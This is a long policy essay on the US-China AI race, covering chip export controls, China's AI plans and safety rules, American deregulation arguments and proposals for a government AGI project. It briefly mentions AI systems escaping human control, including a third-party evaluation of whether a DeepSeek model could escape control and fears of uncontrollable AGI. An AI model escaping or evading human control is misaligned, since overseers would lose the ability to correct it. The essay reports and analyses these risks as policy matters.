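American officials and companies have reacted to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeatedly closed gaps in the controls as Chinese companies found ways to get chips, and DeepSeek's releases prompted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to write an essay on export controls. But several of these exchanges were between the US government and Nvidia, an American company that designed the H800 and the H20 to stay within the rules.

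In Richardson's equations, export controls raise the rival's costs instead of adding to a state's own arms. In the earlier example of two identical states with mild reactions, both settled at an arms level of 2. Doubling one state's cost coefficient would lower its arms level to about 0.9, and the other state, with less to react to, would fall to about 1.4. But if the first state's grievance also tripled, both would return to 2. Controls can therefore slow a race or intensify it, depending on how much resentment they cause.

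The controls are mainly an attempt to stop a rival from competing. The bureau has said their purpose is to "impair" and "undermine" what Chinese companies can do. Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to limit Chinese access to computing power for civilian as well as military AI. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and called China "our foremost enemy." The H200 sales fit neither description well, since a government that believed it was in an all-out arms race would be unlikely to sell its enemy the means to catch up in return for a quarter of the sale price.

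China could still see the controls as a military threat and respond accordingly. Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the same chips can serve either purpose, so Chinese leaders have to take the American government's word for which use it is trying to prevent.

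## China's AI policy and whether China is running the same race

The American argument for racing depends on a belief about what China's leaders want. If they are trying to build superintelligence first, slowing down could let them succeed. But if they mainly want to use AI in factories and hospitals, the United States may be racing a rival that is hardly competing, as it was when it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. China's government has published a good deal about its aims, though these documents may not fully reflect its private plans.

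### What China's plans ask for

China came closest to announcing a race in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. It aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve some world-leading results by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

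China's cabinet, the State Council, gave foreign competition as one reason for the plan. It wrote that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to take the initiative too. The plan then alarmed American technology companies and defence officials, and Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race back to the plan's publication. So each side was reacting to the other to some extent from the start. But the plan was about much more modest technology than superintelligence. The State Council boasted of Chinese work on recognising speech and images, and hoped AI would help with an ageing population, pollution and public services.

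The State Council's "AI Plus" plan (2025) concentrates on getting people to use AI. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, on the way to an "intelligent economy" by 2035. It covers uses from crop breeding to childcare. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but it also calls for better AI chips, very large computing clusters and new kinds of model, which would be just as useful to a country racing for superintelligence.

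The current five-year plan, from March 2026, comes closer to naming AGI. Transformer quotes its promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" but considers the wording too cautious to commit China to any one approach. The phrase may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the same term in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily later explained that the term meant AI that can do many tasks, rather than specialised AI.

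The fourth document is the global AI governance action plan that Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to The Wire China, the plan called for "global solidarity" to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable and controllable, and proposed common technical standards. The plan is good evidence of how China wants other countries to see it, but we can infer little from it about what Chinese companies are trying to build.

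### The case that Beijing has other aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued against the idea of a two-sided race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the supporting argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because China could start to race in response, making it true.

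Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in the Wire China article that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They added that the government had promised private businesses stronger legal protection and seemed to be relaxing state control. A crash programme would normally require more control. They deny that China and the United States are both racing towards AGI, but not that the two countries are rivals in AI.

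Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading new technologies through the economy. He draws on British, American, German and Japanese history and compares AI to electricity. If he is right, AI Plus is an attempt to win a slow contest that matters more than being first to AGI. The attempt may fail, because Ding also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume, as an introduction to his work in Lawfare explains.

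Ding's argument is about economic growth, however, and he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding, 2023). A country that is slow to adopt AI in its hospitals could still build a powerful cyberweapon. His theory also explains what a government should want, and China's leaders may want something else.

Other specialists have reached the same view of Beijing's aims. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had won its debate, especially on government policy. This agreement is some evidence for the view, though not all of it is independent. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article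 is by someone who wrote a paper with him.

An earlier warning about a Chinese AGI project was a false alarm. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

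### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

The heads of China's AI companies speak more boldly about AGI than its officials do. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal.

Chinese labs may mean something less dramatic by AGI than Americans do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But AI that could do all human work would be about as powerful as what OpenAI or Anthropic have in mind, so the United States would still have reason to worry about it.

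In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, and its chairman called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security. Alibaba then promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware, more than it had invested in them over the previous decade. ChinaTalk compared these sums with American companies' existing spending.

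| Investor | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, three-year plan from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China, five-year plan from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Google, 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | $77.8 billion |

The Bank of China's money also has to cover robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft. These figures are nearly two years old, and they make China look like a weak competitor in a race for AGI. But China could still be in the race and spending less because it has less money or can't buy enough chips.

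The state has also moved closer to the companies. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation depends on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. This weakens one of the sceptics' better arguments, that ambitious founders and cautious officials had different goals. A state that owns part of a company whose stated goal is AGI has at least some stake in achieving it.

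The best primary evidence of China's interest in military AI dates from 2017, when the State Council called for using AI to "elevate national defense strength" and for civil-military integration, in which military and civilian researchers share technology and resources. It planned for wide use of AI in national defence by 2025. AI Plus has much less on this subject, apart from a line about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". That may reflect a change of emphasis, but an economic plan is an unlikely place to describe weapons. China's interest in military AI meets part of the test for an arms race, but it does not show that the armed forces want superintelligence.

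Both sides can cite Xi Jinping. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that officials must master advanced chips and basic software. In the same session he warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismissed this as diplomatic talk to avoid frightening the Americans, and a public speech can't prove otherwise, since a government racing in secret would say much the same. But dismissing reassuring statements altogether weakens the believer's argument, because then no statement China could make would count against a race.

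### China's safety rules and their limits

Chinese AI rules apply most strongly when a company offers a product to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of generative AI services they offer to the public and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for the rules and a licence before opening it to everyone. ChinaTalk reported in 2025 that getting a licence still took some companies several months. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and data hidden in the file.

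If the Chinese government thought a few months could decide the century, it probably would not have made its leading companies wait like this. But the rules delay products, not research, and they largely concern political content and social stability. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and loss of control could begin with such a model, before the company applied for a licence.

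The Chinese government has started to address the danger of losing control of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, explicitly includes it. The framework is a policy document, not a law. Officials have also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, but the State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023.

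Xi warned of "loss of control" of AI in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was the first time he was known to have mentioned it as a danger specific to AI. In November he told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to a report by China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

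Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to the party's political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real but small shift. She thought Chinese leaders had treated the safety of frontier models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier. She added that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

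Chinese companies have been slow to publish safety work. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 that found developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. That has begun to change. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for severe risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

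Moonshot went further and gave up some performance. Thorbecke reports that it cut the cyber abilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But anyone can download the model's weights, so people with enough skill and computing power could try to train those abilities back in. A company that weakens its public model could also build a stronger one for a government interested in hacking. The decision is good evidence that a Chinese lab will give something up to make its public models safer, but weak evidence of what the Chinese state would give up.

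### How American conduct looks from Beijing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China, and also for the United States to slow China down, partly by keeping the limits on chip sales. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the response. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Chinese officials have also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

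The complaint is partly propaganda, and China gains from portraying itself as the reasonable party, but it has a basis. American officials have said openly that the chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can do. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal that both countries slow down as a request that China stay behind.

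American talk of a race also affects the debate over AI policy in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the publication Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

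Some people in China see a need for international cooperation on AI and do not describe the United States only as a threat. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, has said that AI systems that can improve themselves will require international cooperation to keep every country safe.

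Each side also suspects the other's motives for offering its technology. Xi presents China's free models and its new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as help for poorer countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees them as a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology. The US commerce secretary similarly hoped that selling American chips to China would make it dependent on American technology.

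This is what a security dilemma would look like, with each government describing its own steps as defensive and the other's as a bid for control. Good intentions would not end it, for the reason Colin Gray gave about build-ups with domestic motives. Even if China wants powerful AI only for its economy, American planners have to consider what else China could do with it, and Chinese planners have to consider the same about American companies' products.

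### How to tell a slower racer from a rival with other aims

China's low spending and small data centres don't show whether it is racing, because the chip shortage would produce them either way. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. ChinaTalk cited an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but found them scattered among small sites, with many underused. A government racing for superintelligence would have a strong reason to pool its chips. Transformer still found no concerted move to do so in May 2026, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that Beijing is not racing.

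China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 also suggests, though less strongly, that China is not running the same race. A government in a hurry would buy any good chip it could get, but one that expected a long race might wait for its own suppliers.

Secrecy would be another sign of an arms race. When American physicists stopped publishing, Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was building a bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI does not yet have the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies give away many of their best models. Giving them away would be strange if AI promised lasting dominance, unless the country was behind and wanted to win users. This openness may not last. Alibaba keeps its most powerful model closed, Reuters has reported that China told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and, according to media reports, Beijing may restrict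 foreign access to Chinese models. But companies might also close their models for commercial reasons, since training is expensive and free models earn little.

A change in official language would mean more if it came with a change in deadlines. The four Chinese plans set dates for adopting AI, but none sets a date for AGI. If the party set one, and its newspapers explained the term as AI that surpasses people, the translation problem would disappear. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, but talk alone is common in both countries.

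The most useful evidence on whether China is racing will come as its models get closer to the best American ones. If it is racing, it should become less cautious as it catches up, and should move its best researchers and chips into one project. So far, attention to safety has increased as the gap has narrowed. State control is harder to interpret, because Beijing might nationalise its labs either to race or out of fear of what they were building. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from July 2026, covered possible futures for Chinese AI ranging from letting companies do as they like to full nationalisation.

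Any of these signs could change in less time than a five-year plan covers. China already has companies near the frontier, and the government could redirect them without announcing it. But training a much larger model would still require many chips in one place, with the buildings and power supply to run them. Those would probably be visible in satellite images, which American analysts lacked when they first guessed at the number of Soviet missiles.

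## The US AI Action Plan and the race as an argument against regulation

American politicians have treated China's progress in AI as a reason to regulate their own AI companies lightly. They argue that rules slow developers down, that a slower United States would lose its lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent. The argument holds only if all three claims are true, and whether each is true depends on the rule under discussion.

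### From Paris to Shenzhen

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025), but added that he was not dismissing every safety concern (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

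Besides pointing to foreign rivals, Vance argued that strict rules would protect established companies from newcomers, burden small firms with legal costs and help governments censor opinions.

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman urged senators not to let ill-considered rules slow the country down (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*). Two years earlier Altman had told senators that the government should license powerful models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

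Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws by withholding money. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and give less to states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also proposed reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under President Biden, in case they burdened AI companies. The plan promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" but did not define the term.

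Cruz followed in September with a light-touch framework that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Some states continued to regulate AI. In November 2026 New York began registering large developers under a new safety law, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

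Trump has made the argument more bluntly. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. When reporters in Ireland asked him about it the next day, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks also defended minimal regulation that weekend.

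Trump took the same position abroad. Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments did agree that month to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, but that governments had to manage the technology's "bad elements" very carefully, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Days earlier, his administration had tightened its rules on AI chips in foreign data centres.

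### Do rules slow developers down?

Cruz's best evidence is the history of the internet. He attributes American leadership online to the difference between the light regulation President Clinton and Congress chose in the 1990s and Europe's "heavy-handed" approach, according to Fox Business's *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. OpenAI separately argues that a patchwork of state laws could slow developers down.

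Comparing two continents cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because they differ in many other ways. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that Europe's digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms, but attributes most of Europe's lag in technology to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the drug regulator collect fees and gave it deadlines.

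These examples don't fully support Abiri's argument. Both compare a fast regulator with a slow one, so neither shows that firms move faster with a regulator than without one. A ten-month review would also last more than three times as long as the lead the best American models had over the best downloadable Chinese one in December 2026. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

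How much a rule slows AI development depends on what it requires. A large company can publish a safety framework and report accidents without delaying a model's release, but compulsory approval before release could take months. The House's ban would have stopped states from imposing either kind of rule.

Some rules may also help AI spread. The White House itself blamed slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly on complex regulation, but also on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". At Cruz's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, asked four executives whether the country needed the government's standards institute, NIST, to support work on AI standards. Three said yes, while Altman thought such standards could help but were not necessary, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). In the committee's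 *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, Cantwell also called AI a race that the United States must win, so she shared Cruz's goal but disagreed with him about rules.

### Would a slower United States lose its lead?

The lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones shrank quickly in 2024, although no federal law required developers to get a model approved. Abiri takes this comparison from Stanford's AI Index.

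| Test | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. But the order mainly required leading developers to report their safety tests to the government, which is unlikely to have taken them much time. China also regulated its public chatbots, and its companies still caught up.

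Sacks could reasonably point out that China's rules don't apply to research, and that the Chinese government softened them before they took effect by dropping a draft requirement that every service get a licence in advance. Reuters attributed the change to Beijing's wish to support the technology. If that is right, Chinese officials also believe that some rules slow AI development.

The case for haste is stronger when the lead is short, because even a brief delay could erase that lead. Abiri argues the opposite, that giving up lasting protections makes no sense when the advantage will soon disappear. The disagreement is over how much a lead of a few months is worth. Even if it is worth a great deal, a rule on public releases would not stop a company from continuing its research in private.

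The White House does not seem to have expected a long lead either. It wrote in the Action Plan that the risks in American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It also encouraged companies to release open models, which anyone can download, hoping that American models would become the global standard. That policy would be self-defeating if the goal were to be the only country with superintelligence, but it makes sense if the goal is to win users.

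Trey Herr, a security specialist at the Atlantic Council, objected that the White House had not said where the race was going, which would make it hard to know when the US had won or whether winning was "worth what we lose to get there".

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

The Hill reported in July 2025 that observers outside the government generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. Cruz thinks winning matters because the winner's values will shape the technology. He said AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control" if China won, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. China's censorship and surveillance at home give him grounds for concern.

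However bad a Chinese lead would be, a rule matters only as far as it makes one more likely. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by q. If the catastrophe would do harm D and the Chinese lead would do harm W, the rule is worth having when

pD > qW

In a hypothetical case, a rule might cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by five. The rule would be worth having only if the catastrophe were more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. If it raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only half a point, it would be worth having as long as the catastrophe were more than half as bad as the Chinese lead.

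Supporters of deregulation can add that Chinese companies might take fewer precautions, so a Chinese lead would make catastrophe more likely. That increases W, but it does not justify opposing rules that hardly slow anyone down, because q is close to zero for those rules. Phrases such as "robust regulation" cover both a 72-hour reporting rule and a year-long licensing process, but the argument is much stronger against the licensing process.

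### Abiri's case that deregulation weakens security

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. He doubts that a lead in AI lasts and that rules necessarily slow innovation. He also argues that deregulation makes a country less secure, even if speed is all it wants. He examines three periods, taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

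Abiri's main near-term worry is disinformation. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices. He recommends labels that show where an image came from and whether anybody has altered it, disclosure of how social media platforms choose what to promote, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that all three need regulation because companies have been slow to keep voluntary promises.

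The administration could answer that foreign propagandists will use whatever models they can download, including Chinese ones, and that no American rule for developers can stop them. This is a fair objection to rules for developers, but it is weaker against rules for platforms, which would apply to fakes regardless of their origin. Vance objected to platform rules on free speech grounds, which don't depend on whether China has an AI industry.

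Abiri's second concern is that AI could give more people the expertise to make biological weapons. Governments can reduce the danger by testing models and checking orders for synthetic DNA, but he argues that both depend on the kind of oversight that deregulation removes.

The White House had partly accepted this in the Action Plan. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen their customers and orders, and it wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommended that the government test frontier models for weapons risks, though in partnership with developers. These proposals count against Abiri's picture of a government that would sacrifice all safety oversight. They also undercut the White House's rhetoric, because it thought a binding rule on DNA screening would make the country safer.

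In the longer term, Abiri fears a race to build AGI, which might escape control and which nobody could recall. Defenders of speed reply that American rules do not bind China, so American caution might only let a less careful country build AGI first. Abiri answers that building it first would give little protection, since rivals could steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards.

His answer works well for some rules, such as a law requiring companies to guard their models against theft, which would both protect the American lead and reduce the risk of misuse. It works less well for a rule that only slowed American research, because the country could then lose its lead without any theft. Abiri thinks international coordination would solve this problem, but that would require China to accept limits too, and he describes Beijing as wary of enforceable ones.

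### Race talk without a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. They distinguished these dangers from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Such talk can make other countries feel threatened and less willing to discuss shared risks. It also favours quick decisions over the slow consultation that a technology like AI needs. And it may start the race it describes, much as false reports of a missile gap pushed the United States to build missiles faster.

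Their argument leaves a problem for a government whose rival really is competing, because avoiding the word "race" would not make the rival slow down, and voters may need to hear about a threat before they will pay to meet it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation. This is good advice when the facts are uncertain, but governments still need to find out what the other side is doing.

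Race language was common well before ChatGPT. Researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition between countries or companies. The number of articles describing AI this way grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most writers used the idea to explain events. A growing share used it to call for action or criticised it, and in the United States the calls for action came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The sample covers only three English-language publications and ends before the period in which the race argument had the most influence.

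Technology companies took up the argument early. According to Abiri, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In their 2025 submissions for the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also said that leading the AI race required "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation", and the trade association NetChoice warned that overreaching rules would help foreign competitors.

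The companies also asked for things other than deregulation. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to work with them on the security risks of powerful models, and Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess such models quickly.

### Did the language change policy?

Officials talked about a race while they deregulated, but it is much harder to show that the talk caused them to do it. In March 2025, Google asked for federal law to override state laws, and the White House moved against state laws in July. But Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, before the companies sent their submissions. The Republican Party had promised to revoke it in its 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform's passage on AI did not mention China.

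The ban on state laws was the clearest test of the race argument, because its supporters relied on that argument heavily. The House passed the ban as part of a very large budget bill, so that vote is weak evidence of what members thought of it. When senators voted on the ban separately, all but one rejected it. The race argument may have helped put the ban on the agenda, but it was not enough to get the ban through Congress.

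Trump kept to the race argument when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Their companies had been the best-known corporate users of that argument, so their lobbying cannot fully explain his position. He may believe the argument, or he may find it useful for reasons of his own.

The administration has also applied the race argument unevenly, using it against state safety rules but not against its own decision to let China buy H200 chips. That fits a government that already disliked regulation and found a persuasive argument against it in the race.

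## Proposals for a government project to reach superintelligence first

Light regulation relies on private companies to keep the United States ahead. Some people who expect superintelligence soon think the government should organise the effort itself, as it did with the atomic bomb. They accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think losing to China is the more pressing danger.

### Aschenbrenner's case

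Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the fullest case for a government project to reach superintelligence first in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of automated scientists, and could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself.

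He expected China to become a serious competitor once its leaders understood what AGI could do. China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought its spies could easily steal American methods. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup.

He also argued, as Amodei later did, that a long lead would leave time for safety. A two-year lead would allow a six-month pause at a critical moment, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He dismissed an early treaty as "fanciful". Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash programme. He proposed offering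 China a deal later, once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return would accept American rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts or a joint venture with the leading labs. He thought that only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competing companies can use a lead to work on safety only if they slow down together.

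This last point is his best argument for a single project, and the 2013 model supports it. In the earlier example, an American company with a close domestic competitor ran a 75% risk of disaster. If the two merged, the merged company's only competitor would be the Chinese company, and the risk would fall to 67%.

Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead has held up less well, because the measured gap of about three months is much closer to his bad case than to his good one. He also had a financial interest in his forecasts. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on them.

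### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. They wanted Congress to allow long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defense secretary give the project a "DX" rating, which moves its orders ahead of other customers'. Both steps would speed up the project, and neither concerns safety. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

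Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners about the danger of losing control. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His answer assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it, and it matters much less which government builds AGI if nobody can control it.

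Kuiken also told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about Germany in June 1942, the month Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Kuiken is right that intelligence can arrive too late, but his rule would justify racing against any capable rival, whatever that rival was doing.

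### The Genesis Mission

The most similar project the government has since launched is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*). The order describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The programme itself is much less like the Manhattan Project. It aims to double the productivity of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the deadline is a decade away. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, which is ambitious for science but not a wartime pace.

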